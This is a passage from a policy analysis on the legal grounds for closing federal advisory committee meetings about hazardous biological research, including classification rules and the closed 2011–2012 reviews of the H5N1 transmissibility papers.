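Officials might want to close the afternoon for a simpler reason, to let people speak candidly. Scientists may hesitate to call a colleague's experiment reckless in front of reporters, and a company's employees may be more open about its failures in private. The Sunshine Act has no equivalent of FOIA's exemption 5, which lets agencies withhold many internal memos and letters written before a decision, partly so that officials can give frank advice.

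FACA's grounds for closing meetings originally came from FOIA, so for a few years agencies could and did use exemption 5 to close advisory committee meetings. In *Nader v. Dunlop*, a 1973 case about committees on food prices, wages and health, officials argued that they could close meetings that "would consist of an exchange of opinions" because exemption 5 would have protected a written record of the discussion.

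In September 1973 the Commerce Department's Travel Advisory Board closed part of a meeting to discuss an internal memo on future programs, and a consumer group, a reporter and a traveler sued. The D.C. Circuit sided with the department in *Aviation Consumer Action Project v C Washburn* (1976). It held that exemption 5 could justify closing a committee meeting, and that the memo did not lose its protection just because outside members had seen it. The judges were not worried about abuse, since the board had closed parts of only three of its more than twenty meetings.

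The full court declined to rehear the case in May 1976, but its chief judge, David Bazelon, warned that a broad reading of exemption 5 could "gut" FACA's open-meeting rule. Under such a reading, almost anything an agency discusses with its advisers could count as an internal communication. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who later wrote the *Common Cause* opinion, agreed. Four months after the court's decision, the Sunshine Act became law and replaced FOIA's list with its own as the grounds for closing advisory committee meetings.

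Congress knew that the new list of exemptions did not protect candid discussion before a decision, because several agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, had complained about it. It passed the bill without such an exemption because it wanted the public to see how agencies reached decisions as well as what they decided. The *Common Cause* judges read exemption (9)(B) narrowly partly because a loose reading would have restored the exemption Congress had left out.

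The change applied only to meetings. The agency could not use exemption 5 to close the board's discussion of an agency memo, but the memo itself might still qualify for that exemption, as the one in the tourism case did.

A later case tested the candor argument for closing an advisory committee's meetings. Congress had created the National Economic Commission to recommend ways to reduce the federal deficit, and had made it subject to FACA. In 1988 the Commission got permission to close all or part of eleven meetings under exemption (9)(B). Its co-chairs, Drew Lewis and Robert Strauss, argued that government economists would speak less freely in public, that members with opposing views needed privacy to reach a compromise, and that partial reports of their discussions could unsettle financial markets.

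In *Public Citizen v. National Economic Com'n* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all of these arguments. Judge Joyce Hens Green accepted that the Commission might find it easier to work in private, but the legal test was whether open meetings would significantly frustrate an agency action. The market argument was unconvincing because Lewis and Strauss had discussed possible taxes and spending cuts on national television on December 11, a few weeks before the ruling. When the judge asked for an example of a discussion that could be open, the government's lawyer offered only testimony on the country's economic history.

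Green also objected to the paperwork. The agenda described closed sessions in phrases such as "Working session on alternative baseline concepts", from which a judge could not tell whether an exemption applied. For some days, the written determination closed more hours than the agenda set aside for closed discussion. She ordered the Commission not to close the planned meetings but agreed that it might be able to close particular parts of a meeting if it justified each one. She also put the burden of proof on the government, even though the Sunshine Act provision that does so is not in the subsection FACA borrows.

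NIH faces a harder drafting problem than the Commission did. The Commission could have described its economic topics more precisely without harming anyone. For the October 20 meeting, a precise description of the scientist's methods might satisfy a judge but also show a reader what to look for. NIH may do best to be specific about everything except the hazard. For example, it could state which grant decision is pending, why an open session would defeat it, and why the discussion needs two hours rather than the whole day.

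### The National Biodefense Science Board's notices

In 2012 the Health Department used exemption (9)(B) to close discussions by a different committee, the National Biodefense Science Board. Despite its similar name, this board was separate from the biosecurity board. It advised the Secretary on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The department had asked it to review a draft plan for medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines for public health emergencies.

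The Department of Health and Human Services announced the first of these sessions in its *Meeting of the National Biodefense Science Board* (2012), postponed another in the Federal Register's *Meeting of the National Biodefense Science Board* (2012), and announced a further one in its *Meetings of the National Biodefense Science Board* (2012).

| Notice published | Closed session | Reasons in the notice | Documents to go online |
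|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 | February 28, 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. | The draft contained "procurement-sensitive information", and early disclosure would limit the Secretary's ability to set spending priorities | "The meeting materials" |
| April 20 | May 23, 1 p.m. to 3:30 p.m. (moved from April 30) | The same reasons, in the same words | "All public materials" |
| August 24 | September 17, 1:30 p.m. to 3:30 p.m. | A reference to an earlier notice "for a full description" | "The meeting agenda and materials" |

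The February notice makes a fairly good case under *Common Cause*. The Secretary would approve the final plan, so there was a proposed action for which the department was responsible. The procurement information also resembles the example of buying land, because a drug company that knew which products the government wanted most could hold out for a higher price. However, the department did not explain this reasoning, and its other reason was weaker. Protecting the Secretary's "decision-making ability" sounds much like protecting deliberation, which the Sunshine Act does not do.

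The closures were also broad. The department closed all of the committee's deliberations on the plan, and the notices did not explain why the members could not discuss its general aims in public and its purchasing priorities in private. Judge Green had criticized the National Economic Commission for much the same thing. The written determinations may have been more detailed than the notices.

By August the department's notice no longer gave the reasons for closing the session, and a reader had to look them up in an earlier issue of the Federal Register. The current regulations require a notice to "state the reasons why", and a bare cross-reference is a poor way to do that, especially when circumstances may have changed since. The February notice is the better model for NIH because it named the document under review, the pending decision and the kind of information at risk without revealing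 any of that information.

Nicole Lurie, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, approved the closures and signed all three notices. She was also one of the officials the committee advised. Nothing in the notices suggests that she acted improperly, but the arrangement shows how little independent scrutiny a closure may get before it takes effect. Although the committee's work concerned biological threats, the department's case for secrecy was about spending, not the risk that the discussions would help someone cause harm.

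### How often committees close their meetings

Closed meetings are common despite these limits. The Federation of American Scientists post *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015) reports that committees closed 71.1% of their meetings in fiscal year 2014. The Congressional Research Service, which produced the figure, found that this was the highest share in the ten years it examined. The 825 committees held 7,173 meetings that year, so roughly 5,100 were closed.

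The figure is more than a decade old and is a poor guide to how often agencies close policy discussions, because it combines committees that advise on policy with panels that score research grant applications. Grant review probably accounts for a large part of the total. NIH relies on many such panels and routinely closes them, citing exemption (4) for patentable ideas and exemption (6), on personal privacy, for what reviewers say about individual applicants. The panels also meet often, which raises the share of closed meetings even if most policy committees meet in public.

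A grant panel has an easier legal case for closing a meeting than the biosecurity board would have on October 20. The panel handles the same kinds of private information at every meeting, so officials can use nearly the same justification each time. The board would need a justification specific to the experiment being presented. If the methods were not classified, not protected by statute and not owned by a company, NIH would have to rely on exemption (9)(B), which would require an actual decision that open discussion would frustrate.

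## Dangerous information that is not classified

If the government had properly classified the scientist's slides, NIH could close the meeting on the afternoon of October 20 under exemption (1) and would be unlikely to lose in court. It could also refuse the journalist's December request for the slides, because FOIA's first exemption, reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, contains the same test of proper classification.

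Officials can classify dangerous information only if the government has some claim to it. Many of the findings that would most help an attacker belong to universities and companies.

### What the government can classify

President Obama set the current rules in December 2009 in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

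- The official has "original classification authority", which is written permission to classify information for the first time.
- The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories.
- The official can reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

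Information about dangerous biology easily fits the categories, which include scientific matters "relating to the national security", the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The damage is often easy to describe because the order counts defense against transnational terrorism as part of national security. The condition about ownership and control is usually the hardest to meet.

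The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. Many biosecurity experts would instead prefer to withhold the details of a new experiment until someone has worked out how dangerous they are.

Classification also expires, and a laboratory method could easily remain dangerous afterward. The classifying official must set a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, although key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay classified longer.

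### Who can classify at the Health Department

For most of its history, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had little to do with classified information. On December 10, 2001, soon after the anthrax letters, President George W. Bush gave the HHS Secretary the power to classify information as "Secret", the middle of the three levels, in the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (2001). Eight years later, President Obama replaced the rules and included the Secretary in a new list of authorized officials, published in the Federal Register as the White House's *Original Classification Authority* (2010).

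The department has rarely used this power. HHS (2012) reviewed its own decisions and counted about 30 documents that it had originally classified since December 2001, some of them drafts. Only four officials could classify documents, including the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. Most of the documents still secret came from the Food and Drug Administration, which had studied how terrorists might contaminate food. These studies easily met the conditions because the government had written them and they described weaknesses in the food supply. Despite the secrecy, the agency used the results to advise food companies on better protection.

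An NIH official who thinks the October 20 slides should be secret therefore cannot classify them alone. Under the procedure in the 2012 review, a security officer in each division makes an initial assessment and sends a recommendation to a central office, which decides. The scientist may also have to act, because a grantee who produces information that he or she believes needs classification must protect it and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it. The agency then has 30 days to decide, so the scientist would have to send the slides at least 30 days before the meeting notice is due to be sure of a decision by then.

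NIH could still ask for classification after the journalist's request arrives. The order allows this if the government has not already released the information, but the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the senior official in charge of classification must direct the decision for each document. The four conditions still apply. If the slides belong to a university, the department could argue that it controls its own copy, but classifying that copy would not stop the scientist from publishing the original.

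### The 1985 policy on university research

Academic research has further protection from secrecy. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, found that a good deal of technology had leaked, but little of it through open scientific communication.

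In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies are to use classification, and they should decide whether it is needed before they award a grant. They may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

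Critics noticed early on that the policy was less absolute than it looked. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved by the directive but found a loophole in it and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers. The exception for statutes is broad enough to allow export controls and any new restriction that Congress passes. A later president could also replace the directive without asking Congress.

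None has done so in four decades. In 2010, Under Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter told the Pentagon that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, told its members that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the policy in guidance cleared for release in August 2025. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research when it screens grant proposals for foreign influence.

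The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concludes that the framework "has largely persisted" because recent security policies mostly concern researchers' foreign ties and funding rather than the results of their work. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the directive in 2024 and found its principles still valid, even though commercial technology now matters much more to the military and China has become the main competitor. Biology is a partial exception, since the government oversees some experiments for safety and security even when they are fundamental research.

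NSDD-189 complicates one of the better arguments for closing the October 20 session. NIH might cite exemption (9)(B) because it is considering a grant condition that would keep certain methods out of the scientist's paper. If the work is unclassified fundamental research and no statute authorizes the condition, imposing it would conflict with the directive. A judge might then ask why the meeting should be closed to protect an action that the government's own policy forbids. NIH would have a stronger argument if it were considering whether to ask the scientist to leave the methods out voluntarily or to stop funding the work. The government's 2012 policy on dual-use research listed both options alongside classification.

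### Three documents about one danger

Suppose NIH wants the board to read three documents about the same pathogen. The first is an intelligence assessment of a foreign group that wants to use the pathogen as a weapon. The second is a university preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) about a specialized biological model that could help someone alter the pathogen. The third is an AI company's unpublished test of how much its chatbot helps people work with the pathogen.

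The intelligence assessment is the easy case because the government produced it, it concerns both intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and an intelligence agency will probably have classified it before NIH sees it. NIH can close the discussion under exemption (1) if everyone in the room has the necessary clearance. The people who write the minutes don't need their own authority to classify them, because anyone who summarizes classified information must carry over its markings. But the order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, and a section that only reviews published science may well be unclassified.

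The preprint is at the other extreme. The university or its scientists own it, the research is fundamental, and anyone can already download it. Even if NIH funded the work, the time to consider classification was before the award. The government could not make the preprint secret now, and exemption (1) would not let NIH close a session that only reviewed the preprint's contents. An open session could still create an attention hazard by singling out the preprint.

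The company's test is a harder case because the government has no claim to it, and so cannot classify it, as long as the company designs, pays for and keeps it, however alarming the results are. If the company gives NIH a copy in confidence, exemption (4) may protect it as commercial information, but that exemption protects the company's business interests, which the company could give up by publishing. If a federal agency runs the same test itself, or pays the company to run it, the same results would be produced "by or for" the government, and an authorized official could classify them.

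This ranking has little to do with how dangerous the information is. An attacker might learn a missing technique from the preprint, but might learn from the intelligence assessment only that the government is watching.

The fourth document is the board's own analysis. Suppose the members combine the preprint with ten other published papers and identify the quickest route to a more dangerous pathogen. Because the board produces this analysis for the government, it meets the condition for classification that the preprint fails. The executive order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the compilation reveals an additional connection that meets the normal standards. This is probably the board's best use of exemption (1), because the analysis may be more useful to an attacker than any of the papers it draws on.

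NIH has to justify closing the session before the members have said anything, when there is no conclusion yet to classify. Agencies with many secrets solve this problem with a classification guide, which lists in advance which facts about a subject are secret and for how long. Staff can then apply the guide to notes and minutes as they write them. In 2012 the Health Department had only one, the Food and Drug Administration's guide for its food studies, and a single expert used it. A guide on AI-enabled biology would give NIH a much stronger basis for closing a meeting. Writing one would take time and expertise, and the department would have to protect the guide too, because it would list the most dangerous topics.

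### Why nuclear data are different

Nuclear weapons information is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if no official classifies it. It belongs to a category that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created, called Restricted Data and often described as "born secret". The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The information stays restricted until the government removes it from the category. Executive Order 13526 leaves the Act's rules in place, so the order's conditions and time limits do not apply to Restricted Data.

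The government has long taken the view that legal limits on sharing nuclear weapons information also cover private work. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews and had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications printed similar information. No higher court decided whether Congress can restrict ideas that private citizens work out for themselves.

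A committee that discusses Restricted Data has a simple argument for closing its meeting. A statute defines and protects that type of information, so exemption (3) should apply. If biology had an equivalent statute, the university preprint and the company's test could both qualify for protection, and who produced them would no longer matter.

Such a law is hard to imagine for biology, which developed differently from nuclear weapons science. Nuclear weapons science grew out of a secret wartime project that employed many of the country's leading academic physicists, so peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they would have before the war. Bomb-making also depends on scarce materials that governments can guard. Biology grew up in open universities and hospitals around the world. The knowledge that helps someone make a virus more dangerous overlaps heavily with what scientists need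 to track outbreaks and design vaccines. A law that restricted this knowledge as soon as it was created could leave ordinary researchers holding secret information without knowing it. The benefit would also be limited, since scientists in other countries could keep publishing.

### Statutes that protect some biological information

Congress has protected a few narrower kinds of biological information. The best known law is the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which regulates "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register to possess these agents. The Act, at 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), bars federal agencies from releasing registration records that would show which laboratory has which agent, details of a laboratory's security measures, or reports of thefts, losses or accidental releases.

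This would help NIH if the board wanted to discuss weak locks at a named laboratory. It would not help with the October 20 slides, because the law covers where a pathogen is kept and how it is secured, not how to modify it. The Act forbids disclosure "under section 552", which is FOIA, so a plaintiff could also argue that it doesn't apply to what people say in meetings. NIH could reply that Congress cannot have meant officials to announce in public what they must withhold in documents. That seems the better reading, but courts interpret the exemptions narrowly.

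Another provision, 42 U.S.C. 247d-7e(e), comes closer to covering such information. It dates from 2006 and applies to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the part of the Health Department that pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines against biological and other threats. The Secretary must withhold technical data from this work if they reveal significant weaknesses in the country's medical defenses that are not already public. A finding that an altered virus could evade a stockpiled drug might qualify. However, the provision covers only information from the Authority's own development program, so it would not protect the work of an ordinary NIH grantee. It also has an expiry date, which Congress has had to extend, so a lawyer would need to check that it was still in force before NIH relied on it.

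The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects what companies voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies. A company that found a weakness in a vaccine factory's controls might use the Act to protect that information. But the Act covers only information submitted to the department, so a presentation to the biosecurity board would not qualify.

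These laws show that Congress can write a biological secrecy rule specific enough for exemption (3) when it is targeting a particular kind of record. None of them covers dangerous methods in general or the results of testing an AI model.

### "Controlled unclassified" information

Agencies also hold a lot of information that is sensitive but not classified. They used to label it in dozens of ways, such as "For Official Use Only". In 2010 President Obama ordered them to replace these labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). Employees and contractors must store documents marked CUI securely and limit who receives them. If NIH marked the scientist's slides this way, it could reasonably tell the members not to forward them.

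A controlled unclassified information (CUI) marking does not give NIH a ground for closing the session. The Sunshine Act does not list the marking as an exemption, and exemption (1) cannot apply because the document is by definition unclassified. Exemption (3) requires a statute, but an agency may apply a CUI marking because of a regulation or a government-wide policy. The CUI rules in 32 CFR part 2002 also direct agencies to base FOIA responses on a document's contents and the applicable exemptions, whether or not it carries the marking.

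Officials can use the marking to find the relevant law, because each category of CUI rests on some legal authority. NIH can consider exemption (3) if that authority is the select agent law, or exemption (4) if the document contains a company's confidential data. If the authority is only an agency policy, the marking does not strengthen the case for a closed session.

COGR, an association of research universities, raised a different concern in 2025, warning that planned federal contracting rules on CUI could "blur the line" between fundamental research and controlled work. If agencies began marking ordinary research results as CUI, they would create the kind of restriction between open and classified that NSDD-189 was meant to rule out.

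### How the Defense Science Board did it

The Defense Science Board, which the Pentagon set up in 1956 to advise it on science and technology, shows how a FACA committee can work when nearly everything it discusses is secret. It regularly closed entire meetings under exemption (1). Its Federal Register notices typically stated that a senior official had consulted the Pentagon's lawyers and determined in writing that classified matters would come up throughout the meeting. They added that the classified and unclassified matters were so mixed that members could not discuss them separately without making the meeting pointless. This reasoning closely follows the *Common Cause* test for closing a whole meeting.

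The Pentagon still announced the meetings and their general subjects, accepted written statements, and published many of the board's reports in unclassified form, sometimes with the classified material in a separate annex. Under Executive Order 13526, officials should use such an annex whenever practicable if classified information makes up only a small part of a document.

The biosecurity board could copy the annex, but much of the rest of the Defense Science Board's approach depends on conditions that the biosecurity board lacks. The Defense Science Board mostly examined the government's own weapons, plans and intelligence, which officials had already classified. Its members expected to need clearances, and its main readers were Pentagon officials who could see the full report and had the power to carry out its advice. The biosecurity board often has to persuade university scientists and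 journal editors, most of whom have no clearance and would see only the unclassified part.

Wider classification would also go against current policy on scientific advice. In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, the White House names engineered bioweapons as a possible future danger and calls for researchers to meet national security officials more often, "including at classified levels where appropriate". But it also promises to "roll back over-classification that unnecessarily constrains participation". The two aims are compatible if officials classify a few biological findings and leave the surrounding science open, but deciding which findings to classify is hard.

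### Recent proposals for AI tests

The government has started classifying some AI testing. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. Agencies may share the assessments with developers where appropriate, and the order rules out any mandatory license.

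The order solves the ownership problem by having the government run the tests, which lets it classify the results even though a private company owns the model. If an agency did the same for biology, NIH could brief cleared members of the biosecurity board on the findings and close that session under exemption (1). But the June order covers only cyber capabilities, and it would not change the status of tests that companies run for themselves. NIH also could not cite it under exemption (3), because it is an executive order and not a statute.

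California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send summaries of some of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. The exemption does not bind NIH, so if a company gave the same summary to the board, federal law would determine whether the public could see it.

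Congress could fill the gap with a provision modeled on the 2006 one for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. It might require the Health Secretary to withhold specific technical details submitted to or prepared for the board if they are not already public and would materially help someone cause mass harm. It should cover meetings as well as records explicitly, to avoid the ambiguity in the select agent law. The rule would apply only to the government's copies and discussions, so scientists could still publish their work and the constitutional question in the *Progressive* case would not arise. Officials would have to decide what counts as material help, and they might be tempted to withhold findings that were merely embarrassing. Congress could reduce that risk, though not eliminate it, by requiring a review of each decision after a few years, as the 2006 provision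 does.

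## The closed reviews of the H5N1 papers in 2011 and 2012

In the fall of 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity privately reviewed two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Researchers at two university laboratories had made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, and they wanted to publish their methods. The work was unclassified, and NIH had funded it. The board advised against publishing the papers in full. Four months later, it met again behind closed doors and largely reversed its advice.

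### The two papers

H5N1 rarely infects people, but it is often fatal when it does. Anthony Fauci, the head of NIH's infectious disease institute, testified at a Senate hearing in April 2012 that countries had confirmed about 600 human cases since 2003 and that nearly 60% of those patients had died (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could.

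An expert panel that NIH convened in 2006 wanted experiments to find out whether H5N1 could become able to spread among humans. NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both teams used ferrets, the standard animal for studying how flu spreads among humans. Fouchier modified a wild H5N1 virus, while Kawaoka combined part of H5N1 with a milder flu virus. Both found that relatively few genetic changes could let such a virus spread between mammals through the air.

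The panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one of its members, the virologist Robert Webster, recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Those concerns emerged in September 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. By the time the board saw the papers, other scientists knew that the experiment had worked, so the board could no longer affect what Bostrom calls the idea hazard, only the data hazard.

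### A review by email and telephone

Most of what outsiders know about the first review comes from Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reconstruction that Nature first published in May 2012. On October 12, 2011, packages containing the two manuscripts began to reach eight board members, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined, along with about two dozen nonvoting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

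Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first opposed any cuts to the papers, which he saw as a "slippery slope". He changed his mind when the data and expert analysis persuaded him that other people could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, supported the research but stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication.

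On November 21 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and that only approved scientists and health officials receive the methods and data. It had never recommended restricting a paper before. Paul Keim, the acting chair, later told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the members unanimously opposed publishing the papers as written but split over whether to recommend redacted versions. He did not give the vote count or say what the minority had wanted.

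The emails and calls are hard to classify under FACA. NSABB's list of past meetings, archived in October 2012, has no entry between June 23 and December 15, 2011. The eight members who received the first packages might count as a working group, which is generally outside the open-meeting rule. That description fits much less well once all the voting members had joined the discussion.

### The session of December 15, 2011

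The board held a formally announced closed session more than three weeks after it had given its advice. NIH announced the session, a conference call on December 15, in a *Notice of Meeting* (2011) published in the Federal Register on December 12. It gave three days' notice instead of the usual 15, explaining that the Health Department had asked it to convene the board as soon as possible because the matter was "time-sensitive".

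The call was closed to the public from 10:00 to 11:30 a.m. under exemption (9)(B), and NIH gave the agenda for that session only as "To review confidential information". The public could dial in to a 90-minute open session at noon. Its agenda covered a draft report on codes of conduct for scientists, plans for future meetings and "other business".

The notice did not mention H5N1, influenza or any manuscript. Given the timing, the closed part very likely concerned the two papers, but a reader in 2011 would have had to guess. The wording protected well against an attention hazard, but it was a poor legal justification because NIH identified no proposed action that disclosure would frustrate. The phrase "confidential information" is closer to the language of exemption (4), which covers business information.

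NIH could have made a better case for closure by citing exemption (9)(B). The Health Department was about to ask the authors and journals to leave out certain details. A request to a journal is a borderline fit for that exemption, but NIH could have described the request in one sentence without naming the virus.

The board had also met in closed session before, in September 2005, to review "confidential information", according to its meeting list. That month it considered two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and recommended publishing both in full. Keim told Nature that he wished the board had taken longer over them, since they raised many of the same issues as the H5N1 papers.

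Five days after the December session, NIH made the advice public in a press statement, which is reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The department had agreed with the board and passed on its "non-binding recommendations" to the authors and editors. The board recommended that the papers report the general findings, explain the benefits of the research and describe the safety measures, but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

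On January 31, 2012, all 22 voting members explained their reasoning in an article in Science. They judged the risk to the public to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication. They also wrote that the finding was valuable because governments could now prepare for a virus that might arise naturally. The article discusses the danger, the benefits and the precedent at some length and includes no methods. A board can evidently publicly explain its advice on hazardous work, at least when the general result is already known.

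### Why vetted access failed

The November advice depended on a system for sharing the full papers with selected scientists and health officials, but no such system existed. Someone would have to choose the recipients, deliver the papers securely, and make sure the recipients kept them secret. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors of the two journals would consider leaving out data only if the relevant researchers and flu monitoring laboratories could still get them.

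On February 16 and 17 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people in Geneva to look for a practical solution. The group, mostly flu researchers, included people directly involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. They could not settle who would qualify for access, which organization would decide, or how to send the material to laboratories around the world without it spreading further. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health officials urgently needed the information, and they preferred full publication after a delay.

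The participants also doubted that redaction would protect much, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This objection is weaker than the practical ones, because redaction might still have stopped or slowed a less skilled person. Casadevall had worried that the papers would serve as a "recipe".

Diplomacy was a further obstacle. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supplied virus samples, and some, such as Indonesia, could easily see redaction as an American decision to withhold results they needed. WHO had warned publicly in December that the research must not undermine the agreement.

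NIH Director Francis Collins told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system quickly, Scientific American reported. The October 20 slides raised a similar freedom-of-information problem.

The accounts differ on whether the plan was still possible by the March meeting. Nature's reporters found that redaction was "effectively off the table", so members had to choose between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it. According to the board's own draft report, officials told the members that they had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring the options. Both accounts could be accurate, because a system that might exist in a year was no help to members who had to vote that week. Keim and several colleagues said afterward that they would still have preferred controlled access.

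The board did not give up on the idea. In November 2012 its draft report proposed four features of H5N1 research that might justify restricting how scientists communicate it:

- The work produces a strain that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or has comparable properties that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs and other defenses are missing, limited or vulnerable.
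- Someone could misuse the results with little further information and readily available skills and equipment.

The report treats these as aids to judgment and leaves open whether a paper must have all four. The board had first asked for an access system a year earlier, but the report leaves the design for later discussion.

### The meeting of March 29 and 30, 2012

After the Geneva meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and at the end of February NIH asked the board to meet again. The next day, Representative Jim Sensenbrenner wrote to the White House science office to ask why the board had considered the possible misuse of the research only after the experiments were over, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012).

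The public knew in advance that the meeting would be closed. On March 26, KFF Health News' *National Biosecurity Panel To Hold Closed-Door Meeting On Bird Flu Research* (2012) summarized a radio network's report that the board would review the papers again and hear a classified briefing from the intelligence community.

The legal ground for closing the March meeting is harder to establish. NSABB's archived list links to a Federal Register notice and an agenda for December, but only to the board's recommendations and a public statement for March. NIH may still have published a notice that the list omits. None of the official statements about the March meeting cites an exemption. Exemption (1) would have covered the classified briefing but not the discussion of two unclassified manuscripts, so NIH probably cited a second exemption as well. The most likely one is Exemption (9)(B), which NIH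 had used in December.

The meeting began at 7 a.m. in a conference room on NIH's campus in Bethesda. The voting members sat around a table while about 60 administrators, officials and nonvoting members watched. Everyone had two hours to read the revised papers in silence. The scientists then presented their work, and the members questioned Fouchier for about two hours. The board also heard from flu experts, public health officials, journal editors and security officials. It spent the first day on briefings and the second on deliberation.

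The most important new information came from Fouchier, who clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. Many people had understood that it killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The members also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. That same day, the government had issued a new policy on dual-use research of concern, promising that agencies would look for such problems earlier.

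### The classified briefing

The surviving accounts document one classified briefing during the two reviews, at the March meeting. NSABB's draft report, which describes both reviews, mentions discussions with influenza experts in 2011 but no classified briefing. The board had held a closed "National Security Briefing" in January 2007, long before it received the H5N1 papers.

Four weeks after the March briefing, Keim described it to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The briefers came from the National Counterterrorism Center and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. Many board members got the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have "undesirable political consequences". When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked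 what those consequences were, Keim said he could not go into detail but mentioned fragile international agreements on flu research.

The briefing was at the "Secret" level, but the members learned that the supporting information was classified higher. They could not examine the data or assumptions, and Keim said they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". He thought the briefing had a "great effect" on the members' deliberations and the board's decisions, and he called the board "perhaps a little bit naive" in such a setting.

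The board was in an unusual position for a scientific panel. Its members could spend two hours questioning Fouchier about his ferrets, and most had the training to judge his answers, but they lacked both the evidence and the background to test the intelligence officers' conclusion in the same way. Fauci was less troubled, and told the senators that he had "a great deal of trust" in the Director of National Intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. Keim thought that such summary briefings might be unavoidable, and that any advisory board would sometimes have to accept one at face value.

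WHO had already publicly expressed concern for the flu agreement, so anyone could weigh the part of the assessment about the diplomatic harm from redaction. But neither the public nor the board could see the evidence for the claim that publication would add little to the risk of misuse.

### The votes and the reasons

The eighteen members who voted were unanimous that Kawaoka's revised paper should appear in full, and they voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Keim told the Senate committee that the votes differed because Kawaoka had worked with a milder virus, which limited the danger if something went wrong, while Fouchier had started from the wild H5N1 virus.

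NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the arguments of both groups. They disagreed mostly about Fouchier's paper.

| Issue | The majority | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the near term | Unlikely, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Possible, because Fouchier's virus spread between ferrets and appeared to be as harmful as the wild strain |
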